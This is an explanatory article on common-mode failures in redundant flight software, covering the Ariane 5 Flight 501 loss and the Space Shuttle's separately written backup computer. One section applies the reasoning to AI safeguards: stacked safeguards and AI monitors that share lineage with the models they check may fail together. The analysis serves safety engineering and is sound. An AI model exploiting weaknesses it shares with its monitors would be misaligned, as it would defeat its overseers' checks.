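# Identical and dissimilar redundant flight software in Ariane 5 and the Space Shuttle, and what they show about AI safeguards

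## Why a spare computer does not protect against a mistake in its program

Rockets, aircraft and spacecraft carry spare flight computers in case one fails. The European launcher Ariane 5 had two inertial reference systems (SRIs, after the French name), which measured the rocket's attitude and movement, and both ran the same program. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), both shut down for the same reason about a twentieth of a second apart on the first flight, in June 1996, and the rocket broke up. NASA's Space Shuttle ran one program, the Primary Avionics Software System (PASS), on four computers and carried a smaller, separately written program, the Backup Flight System (BFS), on a fifth.

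### Random faults and design faults

Redundancy means having more than one unit that can do a job, so that the system can survive losing one. How much it helps depends on why units fail. A random fault is a physical breakdown, such as a cracked solder joint, a burned-out power supply or a memory bit flipped by radiation. It usually affects one unit without affecting its copies at the same time. A design fault is a mistake in the requirements, the design or the code, and every copy contains it from the start.

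Programs do not wear out. Given the same input and internal state, a program behaves the same way every time, which is why the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wrote that software does not fail in the way a mechanical system does. But a design fault can stay hidden for a long time. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) calls a fault dormant until an input activates it, and that input may be very rare. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of a China Airlines Airbus A330 failed almost together as the aircraft touched down in Taipei. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and the crew, braking manually, stopped about 30 feet short of the end of the runway. According to *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023), the software involved had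 supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other sighting of the problem.

### Standby and voting

In a hot standby arrangement, two units run at the same time but the vehicle uses the output of only one. Because the spare is already running, it can take over at once. On Ariane 5, the main computer would switch to the spare SRI if it detected that the active one had failed, provided the spare was working.

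If a component burns out in the active unit, a self-check detects the failure, the unit reports it and stops, and the main computer switches to the spare, whose components still work. The spare does not help if the program contains a mistake that makes it stop when some measured value grows too large, because the spare is on the same rocket, measures the same motion and runs the same program. When the main computer switches over, the spare has also stopped or is about to. NATS, Britain's air traffic control provider, lost a flight server in this way. An action triggered a latent fault, the primary server shut down as designed, and the secondary server, which ran identical software, did the same. Ashmore and colleagues put the number affected at up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers.

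A standby also depends on something detecting the failure, even when the fault is random. *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless and colleagues, 2024), a NASA guide for spacecraft designers, compared two models of a primary computer with one backup. Predicted reliability over a year was 62% higher when every failure of the primary brought in the backup than when some failures went undetected. Engineers typically assume that built-in self-tests and watchdog timers, which raise an alarm when a program stops responding, catch fewer than half of all failures.

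Design faults are even harder to detect, because a program can compute a wrong answer while passing every self-test. *Software Common Mode Failure Incidence* (Prokop, 2022) classified 24 software failures, 20 of them in aerospace. The software produced wrong output in 88% of the failures and stopped producing output in 12%. These proportions are rough, because the sample is small and includes only incidents that somebody noticed and wrote up. Still, a standby computer that takes over only when the active one stops would not have taken over in most of these cases.

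Majority voting can detect a failed unit even if that unit does not report its own failure. Several units do the same computation, the system compares their results, and the majority overrules any unit that disagrees. The Shuttle's four PASS computers relied on the premise that identical computers receiving identical inputs and executing identical instructions will compute identical outputs (Cox, 2007, *Shuttle Architecture and Identical Inputs*). A difference therefore points to a broken machine. The computers waited for one another at set points in the program, and any computer that did not arrive with the right code in time dropped out of the group. After a first failure, three remained, and two of those could still outvote the third. This met the Shuttle's "fail operational, fail safe" requirement, under which the vehicle had to stay fully operational after one failure in a subsystem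 and safe after a second.

The premise can fail on the hardware side. Prokop records that during fuelling for a Shuttle mission in 2008, a cracked diode in another box in effect sent each of the four computers a different signal from the same sensor, so all four disagreed and there was no majority. But voting works well for the ordinary random fault, where there is one bad computer among several good ones, whether the bad computer has gone silent or is producing nonsense.

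Voting among identical computers cannot catch a design fault. If the program contains a mistake, four computers running it on the same inputs all make that mistake and vote unanimously for the wrong answer. A fifth copy would do the same. According to Cox, the purpose of the Shuttle's BFS was to monitor the flight in case a "generic" failure, one in the shared program, took out all the computers running the primary flight software (PASS).

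Identical copies can help against some design faults. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish solid faults, which anyone can reproduce by recreating the conditions, from elusive faults, which depend on intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests. Returning to an earlier saved state and trying again has proved adequate for elusive faults, presumably because the same combination seldom recurs. For solid faults, they hold that the redundant units need separate designs and implementations.

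### How often two units fail together

Suppose that each of two units fails once in 1,000 flights. The chance that both fail on the same flight is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both units fail on the same flight is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. But if one program mistake triggers both failures, the second unit fails whenever the first does, so both fail once in 1,000 flights, as often as a single unit would without a spare.

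The one-in-a-million figure depends on failure independence, which means that one unit's failure on an input does not make another unit more likely to fail on it. The once-in-1,000 figure applies to a common-mode failure, in which one shared cause makes several redundant units fail. Many engineers call this a "common-cause failure."

Most real pairs of units fall somewhere between the two figures, and even a small fraction of shared failures makes a pair much less reliable than it would be if its units failed independently. If 1% of each unit's failures come from a cause that affects both at once, that cause disables the pair once in 100,000 flights, about ten times as often as two unrelated failures coincide. Adding a third copy makes such a coincidence a thousand times rarer but does not make the shared cause any less frequent. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor,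 and Hodson and colleagues include it among the inputs to NASA's risk assessments for crewed spacecraft.

Engineers can estimate a failure rate for electronic parts from their failure history, but an undiscovered design fault has no such history. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear reactors. Its *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the staff who review digital control systems, holds that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely failures from such faults are. Reviewers can still ask what would happen to the plant if one occurred. Identical requirements or designs, identical copies of software, and unidentified connections between systems are among the conditions that make a plant vulnerable to these failures.

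Physically separating computers does little to protect against a mistake in their program. Hodson and colleagues tell designers to draw a boundary around components that share hardware, such as a power bus or a clock signal, and to count any number of failures inside the boundary as one. A vehicle that must survive *f* failures then needs its critical functions spread over at least *f* + 1 such regions. Two computers with separate power and separate circuits count as two regions, but if they run the same software, one mistake can still make both fail. The guide by Hodson and colleagues lists shared software as a source of common-cause failure, along with shared hardware, physical space and external resources.

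### How two units can differ

Identical redundancy means that redundant units run the same software. In dissimilar redundancy, also called design diversity, they run separately written software. One form is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system votes on the outputs. Another is a backup program like the Shuttle's, which takes over when the main program fails.

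"Separately written" can cover a lot or a little. Two units can differ at five levels:

| Level | The two units differ if | A mistake that may then stay in one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | they use different processors or parts from different makers | a flaw in one chip design or one batch of parts |
| Code | their programs are different texts, perhaps in different languages | a slip in one program, such as a missing check on a number |
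| Programming team | different people wrote the programs without conferring | one team's misreading of a requirement |
| Specification | their requirements differ, or prescribe different methods for the same end | a wrong or missing requirement |
| Input data | they read different sensors, or the same ones at different moments | a crash that only one exact value sets off |

Ariane 5's two inertial reference systems (SRIs) were the same at all of the first four levels, and both measured the same flight. The Shuttle's fifth computer was the same kind of machine as the other four, but differed mainly in its code and in who wrote it.

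The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has two types of flight control computer with different processors. Each type has a control channel and a monitoring channel, each with its own program, making four programs in all. Ashmore and colleagues describe a case in which the difference in hardware helped. An air-conditioning failure, together with a batch of parts that did not meet the required temperature range, disabled both computers of one type, and the other type took over.

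Each of the Boeing 777's three main flight computers contains three different processors, from Intel, Motorola and AMD. Separate teams developed the software for them, all in the programming language Ada. During the earlier Boeing project that led to this system, the teams had to ask so many questions to clarify the requirements that they lost their independence. Ashmore and colleagues conclude that most of the 777's dissimilarity comes from its processors and compilers (the tools that translate Ada code into instructions for each processor), and little from the design of the programs.

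Differences in specification protect against more kinds of mistake, since they can keep a wrong requirement out of one of the units. American reactor rules, which the NRC guidance quotes, call for two systems of "different design principles" to control the nuclear reaction, one of them using control rods. Differences in input data are usually slight. Two working sensors at different points on an airframe measure the same air, so their readings will seldom differ enough to keep one copy of a program from failing when the other does.

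There is no accepted scale for adding up these differences. The aviation software standard DO-178C, in a passage that Prokop reproduces, describes the degree of dissimilarity, and hence of protection, as "not usually measurable". The standard therefore treats dissimilar software as an addition to the normal checking of each program, and Airbus followed the same rule on the A320. NASA's rules for crewed spacecraft require the vehicle to survive at least one otherwise catastrophic failure, but leave the choice between similar and dissimilar redundancy to the design and safety analysis. A designer who wants to claim the one-in-a-million figure for two separately written programs has to show that they fail independently, and in experiments such programs have failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

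### The same question for AI safeguards

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or catch harmful behaviour by an AI system, such as trained refusal, a classifier that screens text, a monitor or human review. Developers stack several safeguards to limit the effect of any single failure, a strategy called defence in depth, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025). Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes a typical stack as training a model to refuse harmful prompts, filtering its inputs and outputs, and tracking it after release. The same arithmetic applies as for flight computers. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but once in ten if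 they are perfectly correlated. One possible source of correlation is model lineage, which is the base model, training data and teacher models (models whose outputs a newer model learns from) that an AI model descends from. Some safeguards are themselves AI models and may share a lineage with the model they check. Dung and Mai mention a training method in which one model grades another's answers, which works even when developers have tuned both from the same starting point. Tuning can change each model, so the two are not copies as Ariane 5's two SRIs were, but they may have kept some of the same weaknesses. The number of safeguards in the stack does not show how many weaknesses they share.

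## Identical copies: the loss of Ariane 5 Flight 501

Ariane 5's two SRIs formed a hot standby pair. Each had its own laser gyros and accelerometers to sense rotation and acceleration, and its own small computer to turn their readings into angles and velocities. The active unit sent these figures to the launcher's main computer, which steered by swivelling the nozzles of the two solid boosters and the main engine. On Ariane 5's first launch, from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996, this arrangement worked for about 30 seconds after lift-off.

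### The sequence of events

An inertial system tracks changes in direction and speed, so it needs a known starting direction. The SRI software found one on the launch pad with an alignment function, which used gravity to find the vertical and the Earth's rotation to find north. The function works only if the launcher is standing still at a known place. Once the rocket moves, the function's results are meaningless because it treats real motion as sensor error, but on Ariane 5 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight.

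One of its internal results was the horizontal bias, or BH, which indicated how precise the alignment was. BH depended on the horizontal velocity that the unit sensed and grew as the rocket picked up speed. At 36.7 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began, BH in the standby unit passed the largest value the program could store in the space allotted to it. The program raised an exception, a signal that an operation has gone wrong, and the unit's processor stopped. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit stopped for the same reason.

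The main computer had no working unit to switch to. The data it now received from the active unit included a diagnostic bit pattern, which it used as flight data. It calculated a large attitude deviation that had not occurred and commanded a large correction. The booster nozzles swung to their limit, six degrees according to Furniss in *Flight International*, and the main engine's nozzle followed. The launcher turned to an angle of more than 20 degrees to the oncoming air. At about 39 seconds the aerodynamic load pulled the boosters away from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system as designed. Four Cluster science satellites, worth more than $500 million according to Furniss, were lost with the launcher.

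The evidence for this sequence is strong. Only the first unit to fail could send the details of its failure to the ground, but search teams found both SRIs near the pad, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board read the failure records from their memories. Engineers then ran the SRI software on the ground with the actual flight trajectory, and the same chain of events followed.

### Why the number did not fit

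A signed integer of *n* bits can take 2ⁿ values, from −2ⁿ⁻¹ to 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1, so a four-bit integer can take sixteen, from −8 to 7. Converting 6.2 to a four-bit integer gives 6, stored as 0110. Converting 9.2 should give 9, which is 1001 in binary, but a leading 1 marks a signed integer as negative, so 1001 stands for −7. When a value is out of range like this, the computer can either store a badly wrong number or, as the SRI did, raise an exception.

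The program converted BH from a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold enormous values, to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only values from −32,768 to 32,767. The physical value that this upper limit represents depends on the scale. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, points out that a program may use 32,767 to stand for the largest value its designers expect, which builds an expectation about the flight into the code.

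Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. Suppose, with invented figures, that the stored number climbed steadily on Ariane 4 and reached 10,000 after 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 5 it would be on course to reach 50,000 in the same time, and would pass 32,767 after about 26 seconds. A conversion that was safe on Ariane 4 would therefore become fatal on Ariane 5 without any change to the code.

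### The decisions behind it

The developers knew that conversions could overflow. They analysed every operation that might raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three, including BH, unprotected because protection takes processor time and the project had capped the SRI computer's workload at 80%. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin.

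The Inquiry Board found that Ariane 4's early trajectory could not push BH past the limit. Ariane 5's could, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check. Partners at several contractual levels had jointly agreed to leave BH unprotected. The source code did not mention the justification, which was in a large body of documents where an outside reviewer was unlikely to find it.

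The alignment function was running in flight because of a requirement more than ten years old. On earlier Arianes, the countdown could stop in the last seconds, after the SRI had entered flight mode. A normal alignment took 45 minutes or more, and a short launch window might close in that time. Engineers therefore let the function continue for 50 seconds after flight mode began, long enough for the ground equipment to take back control and restart the count. They used this feature once, on Flight 33 in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two launchers would have common software. The Board presumed that nobody wanted to change a program that worked.

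The partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the SRI's requirements and specification. Garlington concludes that the supplier therefore lacked the information to work out the real range of BH. The tests then left out the trajectory too. The SRI passed rigorous environmental tests that went beyond the conditions expected on Ariane 5, but nobody tested how it would behave during an Ariane 5 countdown and flight.

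A later series of tests could still have caught the mistake. Engineers ran many closed-loop simulations of the complete flight, in which the computer and the simulated rocket responded to each other. The original plan put real SRIs in the loop and fed them artificial sensor signals. In 1992 the project replaced them with software models for four reasons: the SRI should already count as qualified, the test electronics could not match its precision, only a model could simulate its failures, and the SRI ran on a one-millisecond cycle while the simulator ran on a six-millisecond one. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought that the project should have given up some accuracy to test the whole system. Furniss reported the manager of the Cluster project as saying that management refused to approve a system test when it decided to use the Ariane 4 equipment.

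### A shutdown rule made for random faults

The overflow alone need not have harmed the rocket, since nothing in flight required BH. It became fatal because the SRI's specification required the unit, after any exception, to report the failure to the main computer, store the details in memory and stop its processor. The shutdown was final because recalculating the attitude afterwards is too difficult to do in flight.

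The Board traced this rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. The rule makes sense if hardware faults are the only danger, because a damaged unit may soon send bad data and a healthy spare is already running. But on Flight 501 the exception came from software that both units ran, so the rule shut down both units even though their hardware was working.

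The Board thought the rule reflected a general assumption that software is correct until shown to be faulty, and it had reason to believe that engineers had made the same assumption elsewhere in the Ariane 5 software. It recommended that engineers instead treat software as faulty until the best available methods can demonstrate that it is correct, and that a backup policy allow for software failures.

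### Software engineering or system engineering

The Board blamed specification and design errors in the SRI's software. Gérard Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, thought this blamed the wrong profession. In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), he argued that the conversion procedure met its specification. If engineers had built it into a chip with the same undersized storage, the rocket would have failed in the same way, and an inquiry would have called it a hardware design error. The maximum value of BH depends on how the launcher flies, so programmers could not be expected to guess it, and the people responsible for the whole launcher should have supplied it.

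He sorted the mistakes into three groups. The requirements did not list horizontal velocity as a quantity that the software shared with the outside world, or state that alignment should end at lift-off. In the design, engineers did not specify how an SRI might fail, and assumed that a failed unit would stop sending output and that only one would fail. In what he called dimensioning, they made the storage for BH too small and provided only two units without showing that two were enough. He proposed proof-based system engineering, in which engineers state the whole problem and its assumptions and then, before building any module, prove that correct modules will form a correct system.

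Le Lann's later note, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, reduces the causes to one, that nobody passed on the knowledge that alignment was useless after lift-off. Only an engineer who knew Ariane 5's technology could have known this. Flight 501 therefore carried software for an imaginary "Ariane 4.5", a launcher with Ariane 5's technology and Ariane 4's need for realignment.

Le Lann is persuasive about where the missing knowledge lay, but he overstates his disagreement with the Board. The Board also named errors of specification, said that the supplier had only followed the specification it was given, and recommended adding trajectory data to it. Even a programmer who knew nothing about Ariane 5's trajectory could have prevented the exception by guarding the BH conversion, as was done for four other variables. Proofs would not have been a complete answer either, since a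 proof that assumed the wrong range of velocities would wrongly show that the storage was large enough. Le Lann's method would have had a more modest benefit in this case, because it would have required somebody to write the range down and the launcher's engineers to confirm it.

Le Lann's analysis of redundancy went further than the Board's. He argued that it makes no sense to claim a system survives one failure out of two unless its engineers can show that no single fault will strike both units. In his view, they can use identical copies if they prove that the requirements, design, dimensioning and implementation contain no such fault. If they skip the proofs, as Ariane's engineers did, they must use units that differ. He also noted that two units are too few if a failed one may send wrong data, but acknowledged that a third copy of the same SRI would not have helped Flight 501.

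### Would a second program have saved the flight?

Le Lann's two positions are in tension. He wanted dissimilar units where there were no proofs of correctness, but he also held that modules proved correct against the existing specification would have failed as the real ones did. If so, a second, different program written to that specification might not have helped.

Suppose the project had hired a second team to write the software for one of the SRIs. The team receives the same specification, including the rule that any exception stops the processor, and no trajectory data. It writes for the same processor, with the same 80% target, and does not talk to the first team.

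| Feature | Where it came from | Could the second program have differed? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment runs for about 40 seconds after lift-off | a requirement from earlier Arianes | No |
| Any exception stops the processor | the SRI specification | No |
| Nobody checks BH against Ariane 5's trajectory | the agreement to leave out trajectory data | Hardly, without the data |
| BH ends up in a 16-bit integer | a design choice, or possibly a written requirement | Yes, if the team was free to choose |
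| The BH conversion has no protection | a judgement about margins, under the 80% target | Yes |

The outcome therefore depends on the last two rows. A team that kept BH as a floating-point number, gave it 32 bits or chose a coarser scale would have had no overflow, but it may not have been free to do so. Garlington quotes Jézéquel and Meyer, two advocates of a rival programming method, who wrote that an obscure part of a document required BH to fit in 16 bits. Garlington doubts this reading of the Board's report, because he thinks the report is describing the justification for leaving out the protection. Le Lann complained that the software engineers never received a figure for the size. If he is right, two teams could have picked different sizes, and Le Lann's own claim that any correct module would have failed is too strong.

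The second team might also have protected the conversion. If it had found the same seven variables at risk and picked four at random to protect, it would have missed BH three times in seven. But a real team would have checked which variables had a comfortable margin, and with only Ariane 4's flights to go by, it would probably have reached the first team's answer. The chance that both teams would have left BH unprotected was therefore probably higher than three in seven, although nobody can calculate it.

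The history of the Ariane software suggests that a mistake can pass from one program to another through the requirements. Ladkin (2005), in *Ariane notes*, summarised for a mailing list on safety-critical systems an account later published by Colin O'Halloran, a member of the Inquiry Board. The original Ariane 4 unit used mechanical gyros, and its quick realignment function was written in assembler, a language close to the processor's own instructions. When engineers moved to laser gyros, they rewrote the software in Ada. As far as Ladkin could tell, none of the old code survived. Yet the new program still contained the process that later overflowed, although it made little sense with laser gyros. The process had carried over through the old requirements, and the Board's best guess was that it had originally been there for the mechanical gyros.

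This is close to the imagined experiment, since the program was rewritten in a new language for new hardware. It supports the first row of the table, because rewriting the program did not remove a function that was still in the requirements. It is weaker evidence about the overflow, since Ladkin does not report whether the assembler version had the same limit or the same gap in its protection. He also concludes that Flight 501 involved no reuse of software, which is hard to reconcile with the Board's finding that essentially the same inertial system was already flying on Ariane 4. The software seems to have been rewritten first and shared between the launchers afterwards.

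If the second program had avoided the overflow, it would probably have saved the rocket in either position. In the active unit, it would have kept supplying correct data after the standby stopped. In the standby, it would have been available when the active unit reported its failure and the main computer tried to switch to it. So dissimilar software had a real chance of saving Flight 501, but that depended on the second team happening to store or guard one number differently, which nothing in the specification would have led it to do. A different specification for the second team would have been much more dependable. An SRI program required only to measure motion in flight, with no provision for a late hold in the countdown, would have had no reason to compute BH after lift-off.

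### The cheaper remedies

The Board made 14 recommendations. In one, it asked engineers to confine exceptions to the task in which they arise and to "devise backup capabilities" wherever technically feasible. In another, it asked them to reconsider which components are critical, taking software failures into account. It did not recommend a second version of the SRI program. ESA's press release on the findings, *Ariane 501* (1996), described them as leaving the system architecture unchanged, as did *Ariane-5*, by de Dalmau and Gigou of the agency's Ariane department.

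Switching off the alignment function at lift-off, the first recommendation, would certainly have saved the flight with very little work. It also relies most on hindsight, because it removes one known mistake. The Board's more general recommendation, that no software function should run in flight unless it is needed, would remove more mistakes, but not those in the functions the flight needs.

The Board's third recommendation was that no sensor should be allowed to stop sending its best-effort data. The SRIs could have abandoned the alignment calculation and continued to estimate the attitude. This can protect against undiscovered mistakes, provided that they raise an exception. The drawback is that a unit with a broken component, which the shutdown rule was meant to silence, will also keep sending data, and the main computer has to judge whether to use it. That is difficult with only two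 units. *A new generation of IRS with innovative architecture based on HRG*, a paper on inertial systems for satellite launchers, notes that duplicated units cannot reveal a slow drift in one of them, because there is no majority.

Engineers could have tested the SRI realistically before the flight without hindsight or a new design. An SRI cannot physically be tested in true flight conditions on the ground, but engineers can put it on a turntable and inject simulated accelerometer signals that follow the predicted flight. The Board was confident that such a test would have exposed the failure. Garlington agrees that an integrated system test would have done so, even with the same code and no reviews. Such a test can catch bad requirements as well as bad code because it checks the unit against the flight rather than its specification. However, it covers only the trajectories that testers feed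 in, and Le Lann objected that projects stop testing when time or money runs out, whatever level of confidence they have reached.

For this fault, all three remedies look better than a second program written to the same specification. Each would almost certainly have prevented the loss, while a second program would have done so only by luck and would have needed its own development and testing. A second program might compare better if the fault were a mistake that one programmer makes and another does not, in a function that the flight needs, under conditions that no tester thinks of.

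ESA adopted all three. De Dalmau and Gigou list the changes to the SRI for the next flight: alignment no longer ran after lift-off, engineers removed every other function not used in flight, and exceptions no longer stopped the processor. If the processor stopped anyway, the unit's output would freeze at the last valid values. The system simulations now included real SRI processors. The project also reviewed what the launcher should do if both copies of a unit failed, including whether it could continue in a degraded mode. It decided that the standby main computer would no longer shut down its processor after an anomaly. These last measures were meant to help the launcher survive if both copies failed together, while keeping the copies identical.

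### The later record

Ariane 5 almost certainly went on flying with two SRIs that ran the same program. De Dalmau and Gigou describe a single set of modifications to a single design, with no second program planned. Thales (2018), the French company that supplied the units, described those on the 100th Ariane 5 as one product with a consistent record. According to ESA's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018), two units were still aboard in January 2018, when both received the same wrong alignment value and the rocket flew off course. Neither ESA nor Thales states outright that the two units ran identical software, so this is an inference, though a safe one. From 2020 the launcher also carried an inertial system from another maker, according to Exail's *Inertial navigation for launch vehicles*. iXblue's *Inertial Navigation for Space* calls it a "safety" system, which suggests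 it did not steer the rocket.

Ariane 5's record after Flight 501 was good. Le Lann counts the next two flights, both made with alignment off after lift-off, as successes. Flight 157 was later lost for a reason unrelated to software. Rosen (2003), in *Report on failure of Ariane flight 157*, relays the inquiry's finding that the cooling of the main engine's nozzle had failed. Thales' *Ariane 5 sets records with TopAxyz inertial technology* (2016) reports 75 successful Ariane 5 launches in a row by November 2016. Thales also claims 100% reliability "at lift-off" for its inertial systems over 28 years. That period includes Flight 501, on which both units were working at lift-off but stopped 30 seconds later.

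Ariane 5's later flights are limited evidence about the reliability of identical copies. If none of the 99 flights after the first lost both SRIs to a software fault, a standard statistical bound puts the chance of such a loss below about 3% per flight, with 95% confidence. This is far too weak to show that the chance is one in a million. The bound also assumes that future flights resemble past ones. Ariane 4 had flown the same type of inertial system without this failure, but the software failed on the faster Ariane 5.

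## A separately written backup: the Space Shuttle's fifth computer

After Flight 501, Ariane's engineers corrected their one SRI program and tested it more realistically. About two decades earlier, NASA had addressed the same weakness in the Space Shuttle by adding a second program. The Shuttle depended completely on its computers because no cables or linkages connected the pilots' controls to the control surfaces. In SLDinfo's *Two Aerospace Eras Cross*, Andrew Klausman, a technical manager for the BFS, said that in some conditions 120 milliseconds without control could mean losing the vehicle.

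### Four computers in step

The Shuttle's five computers were identical IBM machines, four of which ran PASS during ascent and entry. Each of those four commanded its own set of data buses, the shared lines connecting the computers to sensors and actuators. Each also received the traffic on the other buses, so all four got every sensor reading.

The designers first expected the four computers to run separately and compare answers from time to time. In *Computers in Spaceflight*, a history written for NASA, Tomayko (1988) explains that small differences between the computers' clocks soon put them out of step. Engineers from Draper Laboratory, which had worked on the Apollo flight software, suggested making the computers wait for one another whenever they received or sent data. Each time, a computer sent a three-bit code and waited up to four milliseconds for the others' codes.

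Matching codes showed only that the computers had reached the same place in the program. To check that their answers also matched, the computers exchanged a "sumword" 6.25 times a second, typically 64 bits taken from their latest commands to the engines, control surfaces and other equipment. If one computer's sumword failed to match three times in a row, the others declared that computer failed.

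A failed computer kept sending commands, but the actuators received commands from all four computers, and the three good ones physically overpowered the bad one. Only the crew could cut the failed computer's power. Tomayko explains that NASA left out automatic power-down so that a mistake in the common program could not switch off every computer. Ariane 5's SRIs, by contrast, stopped their own processors after any exception. Cox reports that the Shuttle's designers also worried that a faulty computer might gain more control than it started with. The system did not automatically reassign buses after a failure.

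This arrangement worked well against random faults. On the first free flight of the test vehicle Enterprise, a computer failed just as the vehicle separated from the Boeing 747 carrying it, and the crew still landed safely. Reliability projections for computer-controlled aircraft had put expected losses at three in a million flights with three computers and four in a billion with four, a 750-fold reduction that depended on the computers failing independently. On its first few orbital flights, the Shuttle also carried a sixth computer as a spare, which the crew could have used to restore PASS to full strength after a failure.

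### Why a review panel asked for a backup

NASA had bought five computers so that the Shuttle could remain fully operational after two failures and safe after a third. To save money and time, it lowered the requirement by one failure, so four computers were enough. The fifth handled systems management and other work that the vehicle could survive losing.

Before the Approach and Landing Tests, in which Enterprise glided to a runway from its carrier aircraft, a panel of outside experts reviewed the design. Chevers's *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes* reports that the panel concluded NASA was taking an unnecessary risk by making the first flight without a backup. The panel was concerned that the synchronisation scheme was complex and that the pilots had no direct manual control. Apollo had also flown to the Moon with a digital computer, but its crews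 could fall back on an analogue control system, or bypass the electronics and fire the thrusters directly.

NASA planned to use the backup only for the landing tests and to remove it once engineers trusted PASS. The agency wanted a very simple program, partly because it doubted that it could verify the large programs then in development. Humphrey and Price report in *Flight Software Fault Tolerance via the Backup Flight System* that PASS contained more than 400,000 32-bit words of code for the first orbital flight, and that testing every possible combination of branches would have taken more than 10,000 years on the fastest computers of the day.

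### The three options

Humphrey and Price, who both worked for NASA, described three ways to protect the Shuttle against a mistake in PASS. One was to build more redundancy into PASS itself. NASA rejected this because it thought the PASS designers were already taking every practical measure.

Another option was to have a completely isolated group of programmers write a full second version of PASS. NASA considered this too expensive, and it would have duplicated many functions that a backup did not need. NASA instead commissioned a backup with fewer functions from a "semi-isolated" group, whose programmers worked for a different contractor in a different place. An engineering directorate at Johnson Space Center in Houston managed the contract, rather than the division responsible for PASS.

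The recorded reasons are cost, schedule and unneeded functions. NASA does not seem to have estimated how much protection it would lose by isolating the programmers only partly, or how often even fully isolated teams would make the same mistake. But engineers could test a reduced backup more thoroughly than a full second version, because it was smaller. With either kind of backup there would have been only two programs, too few for a majority vote to override a mistake in PASS, so NASA left the crew to decide which program to trust.

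### From 12,000 words to almost 100,000

The backup for the landing tests was as simple as NASA had hoped, with about 12,000 words of code, of which about 6,000 controlled the flight. Chevers writes that Rockwell International, the company that built the Shuttle orbiter, got the contract, while Humphrey and Price write that Draper designed and developed the software. Both accounts can be true if Draper worked under Rockwell.

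The joint Rockwell and NASA team had fewer than 50 people, and it changed the program only if someone could demonstrate a significant improvement. The team ran hundreds of simulated flights on real flight hardware. Most began with the vehicle in an abnormal condition and tested whether the backup could steady it. At first the backup only had to keep the vehicle steady long enough for the crew to bail out.

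For orbital flight, the backup now had to work during ascent and descent, and in emergencies that required one orbit before landing, so it needed navigation and guidance. It grew to almost 100,000 words. The developers could not build on the landing-test version and started again, about two years behind PASS.

NASA and Rockwell divided the programming into three roughly equal parts. Draper wrote the guidance, navigation and control software. Intermetrics, a company founded by former Draper staff, wrote the systems management and event-sequencing software. Rockwell wrote the operating system and displays and combined the three parts. The parts were hard to develop separately because Draper had to guess how Rockwell's operating system would time inputs and outputs, and Intermetrics could not properly test sequences that depended on guidance software Draper had not yet written.

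| Feature | PASS | BFS |
|---|---|---|
| Computers used in ascent and entry | four | one |
| Developers | IBM | Rockwell, Draper and Intermetrics |
| Code for the first orbital flights | more than 400,000 words | almost 100,000 words |
| Loading | a new load from tape for each main phase | one load for ascent and descent |
| Operating system | urgent tasks interrupt less urgent ones | each task gets a fixed slice of time |

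The difference in size is smaller when comparing the same phases of flight. Tomayko lists about 105,000 words for PASS's ascent load and 101,000 for its entry load, including some software common to both. The BFS covered both phases in about half their combined space. Even so, it was no longer small, and it nearly filled the computer's memory of about 106,000 words.

In its user's guide to the BFS, Rockwell International (1988) describes the program's functional requirements as the same as those of PASS, with some important exceptions. In orbit, the BFS could do little beyond holding the vehicle's attitude. It steered automatically only until the main engines cut off during ascent. After that, the crew steered using its displays, and below 2,000 feet they landed by sight. These exceptions kept the program small, but an error in the requirements it shared with PASS could have affected both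 programs.

The operating systems differed more fundamentally. In PASS, an urgent task could interrupt a less urgent one at any moment. The BFS worked through its tasks in a fixed order, in a basic cycle of 40 milliseconds. Rockwell had argued for this kind of design in PASS from 1973 to 1975, but IBM, with NASA's encouragement, built the priority system instead. Rockwell then used its preferred approach in the BFS. Another reason for the redesign, according to the BFS user's guide, was to prevent a generic error in PASS from affecting the backup. Either way, the difference made the same scheduling mistake less likely to appear in both programs. But it also made it harder for one program to follow the other, so NASA had to make PASS more synchronous for the BFS to keep up.

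### Keeping errors from spreading

The BFS had to follow the flight closely enough to take over at any moment, without either program corrupting the other. The BFS could not send commands on the flight-critical buses until the crew engaged it. PASS requested data from the sensors, and the BFS read the replies and the crew's keyboard entries. It used its own program to calculate the Shuttle's position, velocity and steering commands from this information.

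PASS sent the BFS a small amount of information about its own inputs and timing, so that the BFS could listen at the right moments for the data PASS was about to request. The BFS sent no software-generated data back, so a mistake in the BFS could not put a wrong number into PASS.

To protect itself against bad data from PASS, the BFS accepted only the data it needed to follow PASS, voted on the copies from the separate PASS computers, and then checked whether the result was reasonable. It also checked that each group of data arrived within an expected time window.

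If one PASS computer broke down and sent a wrong number, the others outvoted it. The vote could not catch a mistake in the PASS software, because every copy produced the same wrong number. Only the reasonableness check could stop that number, and it would have missed one that was plausible.

### Taking control

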